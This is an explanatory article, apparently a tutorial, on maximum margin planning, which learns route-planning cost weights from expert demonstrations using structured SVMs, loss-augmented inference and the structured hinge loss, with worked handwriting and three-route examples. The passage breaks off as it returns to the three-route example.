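# Loss-augmented planning: how maximum margin planning learns a reward with a structured support vector machine

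## What does maximum margin planning learn, and from what?

Maximum margin planning learns which ground a route planner should prefer. Its input is a set of maps with good routes that an expert has drawn or driven, and its output is a short list of weights, one for each measurable property of the ground. A planner that uses these weights should reproduce the expert's routes and make similar choices on maps without expert routes. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) developed the method in *Maximum Margin Planning* for outdoor mobile robots. Such a robot's perception software measures slopes, obstacles and colours, but its planning software needs a single penalty for crossing each patch of ground. Engineers usually converted the measurements into penalties with hand-written rules, which they checked by watching the robot drive.

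Maximum margin planning is a form of imitation learning, in which machines learn behaviour from demonstrations. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) divide the field into methods that copy the expert's behaviour directly and methods that infer the objective behind it. Maximum margin planning belongs to the second group, called inverse reinforcement learning or inverse optimal control.

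### States, costs and planners

The underlying model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In route planning, a state is typically one cell of a map grid, and an action is a move to one of the eight neighbouring cells. If every move succeeds, the process is a directed graph and a plan is a path from start to goal. If moves can fail, a plan has to be a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the robot might reach.

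Each state-action pair (s, a) carries a feature vector f(s, a), a list of numbers describing that step. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich suggest picturing the features as a stack of maps, one showing elevation, another slope, a third the presence of vegetation. The cost of the step is a weighted sum of its features:

c(s, a) = w·f(s, a)

The method learns the cost weights w. These weights are tied to features rather than to any particular map, so a planner can use them on new terrain. But a linear cost can only add up the effects of the features, so if a slope is harmless when dry and dangerous when wet, the designer has to supply "wet slope" as a separate feature.

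A path's total cost follows from its visitation counts μ, which record how often the path uses each state-action pair. For a path that never repeats a step, μ is a vector of zeros and ones. For a policy in a world with random outcomes, the entries are expected counts. They must obey a conservation law, so the expected flow into a state equals the flow out of it, except at the start, which acts as a source, and at the goal, which acts as a sink. Recent work often uses a discounted variant called the occupancy measure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), for instance, gives later visits less weight and scales the entries so that they sum to one.

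Now put the feature vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix F. The product Fμ is the path's feature totals, so many cells of road, so many of grass, and the path's cost is

w·Fμ

Two paths with the same feature totals therefore cost the same under every choice of weights. A planner is any algorithm that finds the cheapest μ among all the valid ones. Dijkstra's algorithm and A* do this on graphs. Value iteration, which repeatedly revises an estimate of the cost still to come from each state, also copes with random transitions. (Much of the literature speaks of rewards to maximise. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed.)

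Maximum margin planning learns the weights that a planner uses to compute a path. It learns them from demonstrated paths, usually many, each with its own map, start and goal.

### Why learn from routes?

The obvious alternative is to set the weights by hand. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes what that involved for Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle built for rough country. Early off-road robots only needed to know which ground they could cross. Crusher could cross nearly everything at some risk, so its designers had to put numbers on preferences, such as how far it should push through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch. The right answer depends on safety, distance, energy and perhaps concealment, and nobody had stated how much each should count. Descriptions of rough terrain also often include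 dozens of features per location, many with no obvious bearing on traversal cost. An engineer would adjust the numbers, run the robot or a simulation, and adjust them again, then repeat the whole process whenever the perception software changed.

People can usually show the route even when they cannot supply the numbers. Silver and colleagues write that humans are good at driving in complex terrain but "not good at articulating their preferences in doing so". Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate their method with the same difficulty in ordinary driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how a driver trades off different goals.

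There is some evidence that drawing example routes saves labour. In a timed comparison on a two-square-kilometre site, the Crusher team needed 40 minutes of expert time to classify the terrain and 20 more to tune a cost for each class, but only 12 minutes to draw example routes. That is one trial, run by the people who developed the learning system, but it fits their wider experience that one to two hours of drawing replaces one to two days of classifying and tuning. Neither of these wider estimates includes the time to turn raw aerial data into feature maps, which both approaches require. The drawings can also be reused. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell point out in *Learning to Search* that once an operator has sketched a path on a satellite image, engineers can relearn the costs from that sketch for any subset of the available features.

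Learning costs lets a planner account for distant terrain, which is hard for a program that learns to predict the expert's next action directly from the current surroundings. That alternative, called behaviour cloning, had an early success in ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that steered a vehicle from images of the road ahead. It suits road following because nearly everything that matters is in view. In open country, however, whether to pass a wood on the left or the right may depend on a ravine a kilometre further on. A next-action predictor can account for the ravine only if an engineer has already worked its consequences into the features of the present cell, which is work the planner would otherwise do.

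Errors also build up. A small mistake takes the robot to a state slightly unlike those in the demonstrations, where its next prediction is less reliable, so it drifts further (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). A robot can therefore have high per-step accuracy and still produce poor routes.

In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues trained a classifier on the same demonstrations they gave to maximum margin planning, to predict which neighbouring cell the expert would enter next. Their best version used the same local features plus the distance and direction to the goal. It typically predicted between 70 and 85 per cent of steps correctly, but its paths matched the expert's poorly. This is less surprising given that, at 85 per cent accuracy and with independent errors, it would predict twenty steps in a row correctly only about 4 per cent of the time.

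The comparison is limited because it tests the inventors' own method against a fairly simple classifier, for which they admit they found it hard to engineer good features. Behaviour cloning has also improved since. DAgger, for example, lets the learner drive, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, and retrains on the answers. This reduces the drift but requires the expert's help repeatedly.

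Learned costs can also apply in places the expert never visited. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of driving across a city. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction missing from the expert's routes. A learned objective might instead favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, preferences that apply on any street.

### Many costs fit one route

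The trouble with inferring an objective is that demonstrations do not determine it. Suppose we ask for weights under which the demonstrated path, with visitation counts μ_E, is at least as cheap as every alternative:

w·Fμ_E ≤ w·Fμ, for every valid μ

Setting w = 0 satisfies all of these inequalities, because every path, including the expert's, then has zero cost and is optimal. A search for the smallest weights that satisfy them would return this useless answer.

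Even with zero excluded, the weights are not uniquely determined. Multiplying them all by ten changes no comparison between paths, so their overall scale is arbitrary. Even after fixing the scale, many different weight vectors may remain. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and treated it as the central difficulty of the field. Kim and colleagues work with the set of all objectives that make a demonstration optimal, which they call the feasible reward set. In the linear setting used here, the corresponding set of weights is a cone with the zero vector at its tip, because each alternative path contributes an inequality that restricts the weights to one side of a hyperplane through the origin.

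In Kim and colleagues' discounted setting, a constant reward is as uninformative as a zero reward, because every policy's counts add up to the same total. On a trip to a goal, however, a constant positive cost per cell favors the route with the fewest cells, and that preference may well be wrong.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that the ambiguity persists even when the learner knows the expert's entire policy. They note that it also persists under the usual models in which the expert is more likely to choose good actions but doesn't always do so. Demonstrations on more maps add inequalities that can narrow the cone, but they seldom reduce it to a single direction.

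Ratliff and colleagues aim to imitate the expert's output, and they remain agnostic about whether the expert was minimising any cost function. This is sensible because they then don't need to recover the expert's true objective, which may not exist. But the learner still needs a rule for choosing between weight vectors, because two that agree on every training map can produce different routes on a new one.

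Ng and Russell suggested preferring an objective that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. The support vector machine, or SVM, applies the same idea to the simpler task of sorting points into two classes. Each point x_i has a label y_i of +1 or −1, and the SVM looks for weights w that make the score w·x_i positive for the first class and negative for the second (leaving aside a constant offset). When the classes are separable, many weight vectors usually work. The SVM chooses the one whose dividing line is furthest from the nearest point, and that distance is the margin. Scaling up w scales up every score without moving the line, so the SVM requires a score of at least one on the correct side, y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1, which rules out the zero vector, and then minimises ‖w‖². The nearest point lies at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the line, so the shortest w that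 meets the requirement gives the widest margin. Where no line separates the classes, each point may fall short by an amount called its slack, which the SVM adds to the quantity it minimises. Maximum margin planning applies this scheme to paths, and requires a larger margin for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues observe that this would reduce to the familiar SVM if each problem had only two candidates and the difference were a simple count of mismatches.

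### Three routes across a field

To illustrate the ambiguity, suppose a map has exactly three routes from start to goal, and the only features are the number of road cells and the number of grass cells on a route, not counting the starting cell. The expert demonstrates route E, which has four road cells and one grass cell, or (4, 1). Route A is shorter and mostly grass, at (1, 3). Route C stays on the road, at (8, 0). All three routes end in the same road cell. It is the only road cell that A shares with E, while C also shares the road cell before it.

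E's visitation vector has one entry for each of the fourteen map cells under consideration: five ones and nine zeros. Multiplying by the features reduces it to (4, 1). If a road cell costs r and a grass cell costs g, then w = (r, g), and E costs 4r + g, A costs r + 3g, and C costs 8r.

E has a lower cost than A when 4r + g < r + 3g, or g > 1.5r. It has a lower cost than C when 4r + g < 8r, or g < 4r. The demonstrated route, E, is therefore the unique lowest-cost route exactly when a grass cell costs between 1.5 and 4 times as much as a road cell. It ties with A at 1.5 times and with C at 4 times. The table shows four grass costs, with the cost of a road cell fixed at 1.

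| Route | Road cells | Grass cells | Road cells shared with E | Cost, grass = 1 | Cost, grass = 2 | Cost, grass = 3 | Cost, grass = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (demonstrated) | 4 | 1 | all | 5 | **6** | **7** | 9 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | **4** | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | **8** |

The planner takes the short cut along A when grass and road have the same penalty, and the long way round by C when grass has five times the penalty of road. Grass penalties of 2 and 3 both reproduce the expert's choice, and the demonstration gives no reason to prefer either.

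Ratios that fit the first demonstration can produce different paths on another map. Suppose the robot can either cross two cells of grass or follow five cells of road. At a grass-to-road cost ratio of 2, the grass costs 4 and the road costs 5, so the planner crosses the grass. At a ratio of 3, the grass costs 6, so the planner stays on the road. If the expert also demonstrated this second crossing and chose the grass, the consistent interval would shrink to between 1.5 and 2.5, which still contains many possible ratios. With only the first demonstration, the learner needs a way to choose a ratio between 1.5 and 4.

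## What did structured SVMs and max-margin Markov networks supply?

The SVM described above sorts points into two classes. Predicting a route is harder, because a route consists of many linked steps and a single map allows a vast number of routes. A structured SVM extends the margin idea to labels with many parts, such as sequences, trees or paths. Researchers developed it in the early 2000s, mainly for language and handwriting, and Ratliff and colleagues applied it to planning in 2006.

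### A whole word as one label

In handwriting recognition the input is a row of images, one per letter, and the output is a word. *Learning a two-stage SVM/CRF sequence classifier* (Hoefel, 2008) uses the word "fern" to show the weakness of classifying each image separately. The handwritten r and n may look almost identical, so a letter-by-letter classifier might return "fenn", "ferr" or "fenr". A program that labels the whole word at once can also use what it has learned about which letters tend to be neighbours in English.

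But if the whole word is the label, an eight-letter word has 26⁸ possible labels, or about 209 billion. That is too many to list in practice, and any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them.

The way out is to build the cost of a word from small parts. *A Multi-Plane Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Training Structural SVMs* (2014) describes a typical set of features for this task. Each image has 128 pixels. For every letter of the alphabet and every pixel, one feature counts how often that pixel is on in the images that carry that letter, which makes 26 × 128 = 3,328 features. For every ordered pair of letters, another feature counts how often the two stand side by side, which adds 676. If f(x, y) is the list of these counts for images x and spelling y, the cost of the spelling is w·f(x, y), and 4,004 weights are enough to price all 209 billion spellings. (As with routes,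 good labels have low costs here.)

Costs of this form also make the lowest-cost spelling easy to find. The Viterbi algorithm works through the word from left to right. At each position, and for each of the 26 letters, it keeps only the lowest-cost spelling so far that ends in that letter. Moving on one position takes 26 × 26 comparisons, so an eight-letter word, which requires seven moves, needs 4,732. The algorithm in effect finds a shortest path through a grid whose eight columns are the positions in the word and whose 26 rows are the letters.

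### A margin that counts wrong letters

To train the weights, we need a version of the margin for more than two classes. Most earlier methods split such a problem into several two-class problems. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, instead defined a margin for all the classes together and trained them in one optimisation. Write t for the correct label, y for any other, and

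Δf(y) = f(x, y) − f(x, t)

for the difference in their features. Then w·Δf(y) is the amount by which y costs more than the correct label. The multiclass SVM makes the smallest of these amounts as large as possible:

maximise γ, subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and w·Δf(y) ≥ γ for every wrong y

Without the limit on ‖w‖, scaling up w would increase γ for ever.

In the usual multiclass SVM, each class has its own weight vector. *Predicting Structured Objects with Support Vector Machines* (Joachims, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) points out that this is unworkable when every possible output is a class, because there are far too many weights and nothing learned about one output carries over to another. Shared features such as the letter and pixel counts solve both problems, but the margin still treats all mistakes alike. "Fenn" has one wrong letter and "tusk" has four, yet both must have a cost at least γ higher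 than that of "fern".

In 2003 Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, in *Max-Margin Markov Networks*, proposed that the margin should grow with the number of wrong letters. If Δt(y) is that number, which is the Hamming loss, the program becomes

maximise γ, subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and w·Δf(y) ≥ γ Δt(y) for every y

Now the cost of "fenn" has to be γ higher than that of "fern", the cost of "barn" 2γ higher and the cost of "tusk" 4γ higher. This suits a task in which people measure success by the proportion of letters the program gets right. It also suits a cost that is summed over letters. A spelling with four wrong letters can gain extra cost at four places, so a margin per letter is about as hard to achieve for spellings with many wrong letters as for those with few.

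The program is easier to solve in another form. Suppose some weights achieve a positive γ. Dividing each requirement by γ gives

(w/γ)·Δf(y) ≥ Δt(y)

Call the rescaled weights v = w/γ. At the best solution ‖w‖ is exactly 1, because if it were shorter we could lengthen w and increase γ in the same proportion. The length of v is therefore 1/γ. Making γ as large as possible is the same as making ‖v‖ as small as possible, and the smallest ‖v‖ also gives the smallest ½‖v‖², which is smoother and has a simpler derivative. Since v is now the only unknown vector, we can rename it w:

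minimise ½‖w‖², subject to w·Δf(y) ≥ Δt(y) for every y

If the best unit-length weights achieve γ = 0.25, for instance, the new weights have length 4, and the cost of "fenn" must exceed the cost of "fern" by 1 instead of 0.25. The ranking of spellings doesn't change. In this form the margin is in units of loss, and the smaller the best γ is, the longer w has to be. As in the two-class SVM, the requirements also rule out the zero vector.

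Real handwriting seldom allows every requirement to hold. Two writers may produce the same image for an r and an n. Taskar and colleagues therefore give each training word x a slack ξₓ and add the slacks to the quantity they minimise:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σₓ ξₓ, subject to w·Δf(y) ≥ Δt(y) − ξₓ for every x and y

The designer chooses the constant C. Raising it puts more emphasis on fitting the training words and less on keeping the weight vector short. All the spellings of a training word share one slack, so the smallest slack allowed is the largest violation by any spelling, the maximum over y of Δt(y) − w·Δf(y). This maximum can't be negative, because the correct spelling contributes zero.

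### From billions of multipliers to a few thousand sums

This program still has 209 billion requirements for each eight-letter training word. Taskar and colleagues shrank it by working on its dual, an equivalent problem with one variable, called a multiplier, for each requirement. With α(y) as the multiplier for spelling y, the dual is

maximise Σ α(y) Δt(y) − ½‖Σ α(y) Δf(y)‖²

where the sums run over all training words and all their spellings. The multipliers cannot be negative, and those for any one training word must add up to C. Once we have them, the weights are w = Σ α(y) Δf(y), so α(y) measures how strongly a spelling influences the solution.

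The multipliers are non-negative and have a fixed total, so they behave like a probability distribution over words. The two parts of the dual depend on the average number of wrong letters and the average feature difference under that distribution. Both quantities are sums over single letters and neighbouring pairs, so their averages depend only on the total multiplier for each letter at each position, called a node marginal, and for each pair of letters at neighbouring positions, called an edge marginal. Suppose C = 1, the correct word is "fern", and the multipliers are 0.5 for "fern", 0.3 for "fenn" and 0.2 for "barn". The average number of wrong letters is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. Adding the node marginals of the wrong letters gives the same answer: 0.2 for the b, 0.2 for the a and 0.3 for the n in third place. An eight-letter word has 208 node marginals and 4,732 edge marginals, so fewer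 than 5,000 numbers replace 209 billion multipliers.

The marginals have to agree with each other. In the example, the pairs in second and third place are "er" with 0.5, "en" with 0.3 and "ar" with 0.2. The marginals of the two pairs that end in r sum to 0.7, which must equal the node marginal for r in third place. This constraint corresponds to the conservation law for visitation counts.

Taskar and colleagues proved that these local checks are sufficient when the graph of linked labels is a forest, meaning that it has no loops, as when each letter in a row is linked to the next. The smaller program then has exactly the same optimal weights as the original. This guarantee does not hold for graphs with loops. For example, if three labels, each either a or b, are all linked to one another, each linked pair could be assigned "ab" half the time and "ba" half the time. Every local check succeeds,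 but no distribution can produce these marginals, because three two-valued labels cannot all differ.

For graphs with small loops, adding links and variables for groups of three or more labels makes the program exact again, but the program grows exponentially with the size of the group. For densely linked graphs, Taskar and colleagues solved the program with only the local checks and accepted an approximate solution. They tried this on web pages from four computer science departments, training on three and testing on the fourth. Two pages were linked in the graph if one linked to the other. The error rate was 40 per cent lower than that of a similar network trained by likelihood, and 51 per cent lower than that of an SVM that used only the words.

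The max-margin Markov network takes its name from the Markov network, a graph-based model that scores a set of labels through the links between them. The dual uses features only in dot products, so it can also use kernels, which are functions that compute the dot product of much longer feature lists without writing the lists out. For example, a quadratic kernel on pixels in effect adds a feature for every pair of pixels.

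### What happened on the handwriting data

Taskar and colleagues tested the method on about 6,100 handwritten words, averaging about eight letters, from 150 writers. They divided the words into ten folds, each with about 600 words for training and 5,500 for testing. Hoefel notes that this is unusual, since cross-validation normally trains on the larger share. They compared their networks with logistic regression and SVMs, which labelled each letter separately, and with conditional random fields (CRFs). Like their networks, CRFs take neighbouring letters into account, but they are trained to maximise the probability of the correct words, without a margin.

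With linear features, the max-margin network made 16 per cent fewer letter errors than the CRF. It made about as many as an SVM that used a cubic kernel but did not use neighbouring letters. With a cubic kernel, the network made 45 per cent fewer errors than the CRF and about a third fewer than the best earlier approach.

Taskar and colleagues give the absolute error rates only as bars in a chart, but *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) lists accuracies for the same small-training task. Converted into errors, they are:

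| Method | Uses neighbouring letters? | Wrong letters, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | no | 31.4 |
| SVM, linear | no | 24.3 |
| SVM, quadratic kernel | no | 17.4 |
| Max-margin Markov network, linear | yes | 19.0 |
| Max-margin Markov network, quadratic kernel | yes | 13.0 |

If the linear network was wrong on 19 per cent of letters, the CRF must have been wrong on roughly 23 per cent and the cubic network on about 12 per cent. The SVMs and the networks in the table were trained with different software, so small differences between their error rates mean little.

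The idea that matters most for planning is the margin that grows with the loss, and none of these comparisons isolates it. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007) came closer in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*. Using the same data and the same split into 600 and 5,500 words, they trained three versions of a linear sequence model: one with a loss-scaled margin, one with a fixed margin of 1 for every wrong word, and a perceptron, which has no margin. The loss-scaled version, with an average error of 20 per cent, did noticeably better on unseen words than the other two. The fixed-margin version came second, and the perceptron, which overfitted quickly, came last. The order was the same whether they counted wrong letters or wrong words. All three versions used the same step-size rule and regularisation setting, so separate tuning might have narrowed the gaps, but this is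 fairly direct evidence that scaling the margin helps.

The linear model's error also fell, to 13 per cent, when Ratliff and colleagues reversed the split and trained on 5,500 words. In *Optical Character Recognition*, a summary of the same work, they note that the quadratic and cubic kernels had done about as well with 600 words. Earlier teams had often used only small subsets of the data because methods that solve the dual need so much memory.

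The data set is also easier than it looks. The version in common use has 6,877 handwritten samples of only 55 different words, according to *Word Recognition with Deep Conditional Random Fields* (2016). A model can therefore learn a good deal about which letters appear next to each other from a very small vocabulary, and the gain might be smaller on ordinary text. Later methods have also overtaken these results. The deep model in that paper gets 1.6 per cent of whole words wrong, compared with 53.2 per cent for a plain CRF.

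### Any loss the designer chooses

The factored program requires the loss to be a sum over the same parts as the features. The number of wrong letters is such a sum, but many natural measures of error aren't. For example, researchers who predict the grammatical structure of a sentence usually judge the predicted tree by its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that were predicted. That score is a ratio for the whole tree, so it doesn't split into a sum over the nodes.

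Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, allowed any bounded loss L(y) that is zero for the correct label and positive for every other. They also described two ways to bring it into the program. Margin rescaling generalises the 2003 rule and puts the loss where the number of wrong letters used to be:

w·Δf(y) ≥ L(y) − ξ

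Slack rescaling keeps a margin of 1 for every wrong label and makes violations more expensive when the loss is high:

w·Δf(y) ≥ 1 − ξ / L(y)

The smallest slack that satisfies each inequality is max(0, L(y) − w·Δf(y)) for margin rescaling and max(0, L(y) × (1 − w·Δf(y))) for slack rescaling.

If the correct label is "fern", the label "barn" has two wrong letters, so L = 2. If the current weights give "barn" a cost 0.5 higher than that of "fern", the slack is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 under margin rescaling and 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 under slack rescaling. The table shows how the two slacks for "barn" change with the weights.

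| Extra cost of "barn" over "fern" | Slack, margin rescaling | Slack, slack rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

When the cost of "barn" is no higher than that of "fern", the program might choose "barn", and both slacks are at least as large as the loss of 2. Reducing the slack therefore also holds down the training loss. The two rules differ once "fern" has the lower cost. Under slack rescaling, "barn" adds no slack once its cost is 1 higher, whereas under margin rescaling it adds slack until the gap equals its loss, even if it is no longer close to being chosen.

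How much the choice between the two rescalings matters depends on the task. Tsochantaridis and colleagues compared them, and a version with no rescaling, at finding names of people, places and organisations in Spanish news text. All three had a test error of 5.1 per cent. Most of the wrong labellings that shaped the solution differed from the correct one in a single place, so L = 1 and the two formulas are identical. We therefore can't infer much from this result about tasks in which the wrong answers that shape the solution differ from the correct one in many places, as two routes across a map often do.

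Training for a particular loss can also make a model's mistakes milder without making them less frequent. In another experiment, Tsochantaridis and colleagues sorted patent documents into 160 groups arranged in a tree, and set the loss to the height of the lowest branch that joined the predicted group to the true one. With four training documents per group, using this loss in an otherwise standard SVM cut the average loss from 1.36 to 1.30, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 28.3 to 27.5 per cent. With two documents per group, the loss fell from 1.54 to 1.39 and the accuracy stayed the same. The effects are small but in the expected direction.

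### A search in place of a list

Tsochantaridis and colleagues didn't need to write out every requirement, or compress them all into marginals. Their training algorithm keeps a short working list and repeatedly adds the requirement that the current weights violate most. The only thing it needs from the output space is a way to find that worst label. Under margin rescaling, the worst label is the one that minimises

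w·f(x, y) − L(y)

This is the ordinary prediction problem with the loss subtracted from the cost, and Joachims and colleagues call it loss-augmented inference. The lecture slides *Structure and Support Vector Machines* describe the label it finds as "both high-scoring and dangerous", meaning that it has a low cost and a high loss. For handwriting with the Hamming loss, only the letter costs change. At the third position in "fern", the cost of every letter except r drops by 1, and the other positions change in the same way. The Viterbi algorithm then runs as before.

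Slack rescaling makes the search harder because the loss multiplies the cost difference, so the loss can't be subtracted letter by letter. When the loss can take only a few values, one solution is to find the lowest-cost label at each value and then compare those labels. For an eight-letter word under the Hamming loss, this takes eight restricted searches instead of one ordinary search. Joachims and colleagues concentrate on margin rescaling because it is slightly simpler.

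To apply a structured SVM to a new problem, a designer has to supply four things: the features, the loss, a method of prediction and a method of loss-augmented prediction. The labels do not have to form a Markov network. In *Learning Structured Prediction Models*, Taskar et al. (2005) extended large-margin training to problems where prediction is a combinatorial optimisation, such as finding the best matching between pairs of items. They used it to predict which parts of a protein bond with each other.

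Route planning fits the same pattern. Even if a robot can move only east or south, a 50-by-50 grid has more than 10²⁸ routes between opposite corners, too many to list. But a route's cost is a sum over its steps, just as a word's cost is a sum over its letters and letter pairs, and planners can already find the lowest-cost route quickly. Ratliff and colleagues could therefore use margin rescaling with a planner in place of the Viterbi algorithm.

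The loss needed some adjustment because two routes may differ in length, whereas "fern" and "barn" have the same number of letters and can be compared position by position. For simple paths, Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the cells that a route visits and the expert's route does not. In the earlier example of three routes across a field, A has three such cells and C has six, so the demonstrated route E must have a cost at least 3 lower than A's and at least 6 lower than C's, apart from any slack.

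## How does a planner take over the inference step?

A structured SVM needs two searches: an ordinary one, which finds the lowest-cost label when it makes a prediction, and a loss-augmented one, which finds the label that most violates its margin during training. When the labels are paths, one planner can do both. The loss-augmented search only needs a different input, because subtracting the loss from a cost map leaves another cost map. Ratliff and colleagues built maximum margin planning on this fact. Each ingredient of the handwriting task has a counterpart in route planning:

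| | Handwriting | Route planning |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a row of letter images | a map with a start and a goal |
| Label | a spelling | a path, as visitation counts μ |
| Parts that carry costs | letters and neighbouring pairs | state-action pairs |
| Cost of a label | w·f(x, y) | w·Fμ |
| Search for the cheapest label | Viterbi algorithm | Dijkstra, A* or value iteration |
| Loss | number of wrong letters | sum of the loss field along the path |

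*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes route-finding in similar terms, as classification with infinitely many classes, one for each valid route. (The number is infinite because a route may circle a block any number of times.)

The loss field l assigns each state-action pair a nonnegative number, and a path's task loss is the sum of these numbers along the path, L(μ) = l·μ. If the loss counts the cells a path enters that are off the demonstrated path, the field is 1 for a step into such a cell and 0 for any other step. Some natural losses don't split into a sum over steps, and the derivation below doesn't cover them.

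### From one requirement per path to one plan

Take a single training map, with demonstrated path μ_E and slack ξ. Margin rescaling gives one requirement for each alternative path:

w·Fμ_E ≤ w·Fμ − l·μ + ξ, for every valid μ

There are too many of these requirements to list. But the left-hand side and the slack are the same in all of them, and a number is no greater than every member of a set exactly when it is no greater than the smallest member. One inequality can therefore replace the whole list:

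w·Fμ_E ≤ min over μ of (w·Fμ − l·μ) + ξ

Both terms inside the minimum are linear in μ, so we can factor it out:

w·Fμ − l·μ = (w·F − l)·μ

Here w·F is the ordinary cost map, with one cost per state-action pair. Subtracting the loss field entry by entry gives the loss-augmented cost map:

c̃(s, a) = w·f(s, a) − l(s, a)

Finding the minimum now means finding the valid path with the lowest total cost under c̃, which is the ordinary planning problem on the same map with different costs. If the demonstrated path's cost is within ξ of the cost the planner finds, all the requirements hold.

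This argument does not depend on how the planner works. *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, a summary of the method by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, lists A*, Dijkstra and solvers for Markov decision processes as planners that can be trained this way. The argument also holds when moves can fail. In that case μ holds a policy's expected counts, l·μ is the policy's expected loss, and the algebra stays the same.

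Ratliff and colleagues also give a way to enforce all the requirements without calling a planner. They replace the minimum with extra unknowns, much as the max-margin Markov network replaces its multipliers with marginals. Each state s gets an unknown v(s), which may not exceed the augmented cost of any step out of s plus the v of the state it leads to. If v is zero at the goal, v(start) can be at most the lowest augmented cost of any path. The single condition w·Fμ_E ≤ v(start) + ξ then covers every alternative. A 50-by-50 grid with eight possible moves per cell needs just under 20,000 of these inequalities for each training map, which is manageable, but a grid of a million cells needs about 8 million. *Learning to Search* describes the resulting program as too large to solve in practice for many problems. Calling a fast planner repeatedly avoids building it.

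### Removing the slack

With N training maps, each with its own features Fᵢ, loss field lᵢ and demonstrated path μᵢ, the full program is

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖², subject to w·Fᵢμᵢ ≤ min over μ of (w·Fᵢ − lᵢ)·μ + ξᵢ for every i

All the maps share the same weights w. As before, the penalty on ‖w‖² stops the learner from meeting every margin just by scaling up w. The constant λ replaces the structured SVM's C but has the opposite effect. Dividing the earlier objective by CN gives λ = 1/(CN), so a higher λ puts more emphasis on keeping w short and less on fitting the demonstrations.

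Since the program minimises the slacks, each one ends up exactly as large as its requirement forces it to be:

ξᵢ = w·Fᵢμᵢ − min over μ of (w·Fᵢ − lᵢ)·μ

Substituting this expression removes both the slacks and the constraints, and leaves a function of the weights alone:

R(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ [w·Fᵢμᵢ − min over μ of (w·Fᵢ − lᵢ)·μ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The quantity in square brackets is the structured hinge loss. The demonstrated path is one of the valid paths and has zero loss, so the minimum can't be higher than w·Fᵢμᵢ, and the hinge loss is therefore never negative.

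To see that the hinge is convex, write it as a maximum:

max over μ of [w·Fᵢ(μᵢ − μ) + lᵢ·μ]

For any fixed path, the expression in brackets is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of w, so its graph is a flat plane. The hinge at each w is the height of the highest plane there. At the midpoint between two weight vectors, the height of the highest plane is the average of that same plane's heights at the two ends, where it can't be above the hinge. The hinge at the midpoint is therefore no higher than the average of the hinge at the two ends. The same argument works for any other point between them, so the hinge is convex, and an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also global.

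The term (λ/2)‖w‖² curves upwards in every direction, so R has exactly one minimum whenever λ is positive. This gives the learner the rule it lacked for choosing among the many weight vectors that fit a demonstration. However, the choice depends on the units of the features. Ratliff and colleagues point out that a feature with ten times the range of another can produce the same variation in cost with a much smaller weight, so it is likely to dominate the solution.

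In their 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues modified the objective by dividing each hinge by the length of the demonstrated path, to make examples of different lengths comparable, and then squaring the result. They also suggest that engineers who already have a rough idea of the weights could penalise distance from that guess instead of from zero.

### Why a small hinge guarantees a good path

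Training minimises the hinge, but the designer cares about the path the robot will take. Let μ̂ be the path that the planner returns for weights w when no loss has been subtracted. Then

hinge ≥ w·Fμ_E − (w·Fμ̂ − l·μ̂)

= (w·Fμ_E − w·Fμ̂) + L(μ̂)

≥ L(μ̂)

The first line holds because the minimum in the hinge is no higher than the augmented cost of μ̂. The second line only rearranges the terms. The third holds because μ̂ is the lowest-cost path under w, so the difference in brackets can't be negative.

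The hinge on a training map is therefore at least as large as the task loss of the path the planner would choose there. If the loss counts cells off the demonstrated path and the hinge averages 2 over the training maps, the planner's paths include at most two such cells on average. This loss is always a whole number, so a hinge below 1 on a map means the planner's path stays on the demonstrated cells. Similarly, *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (2021) notes that the two-class SVM's loss is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

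The bound applies only to maps in the training set, and it may be loose. It can also stay well above zero if the features are too poor. Suppose an alternative path has the same feature totals as the demonstrated one, perhaps because it goes round the other side of a symmetrical hill. The two paths have the same reward under all weights, so the hinge is always at least that alternative's loss.

### The three routes again

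In the earlier example, the (road, grass) cell counts are (4, 1) for the demonstrated route E, (1, 3) for A and (8, 0) for C. The task losses are L(A) = 3 and L(C) = 6.

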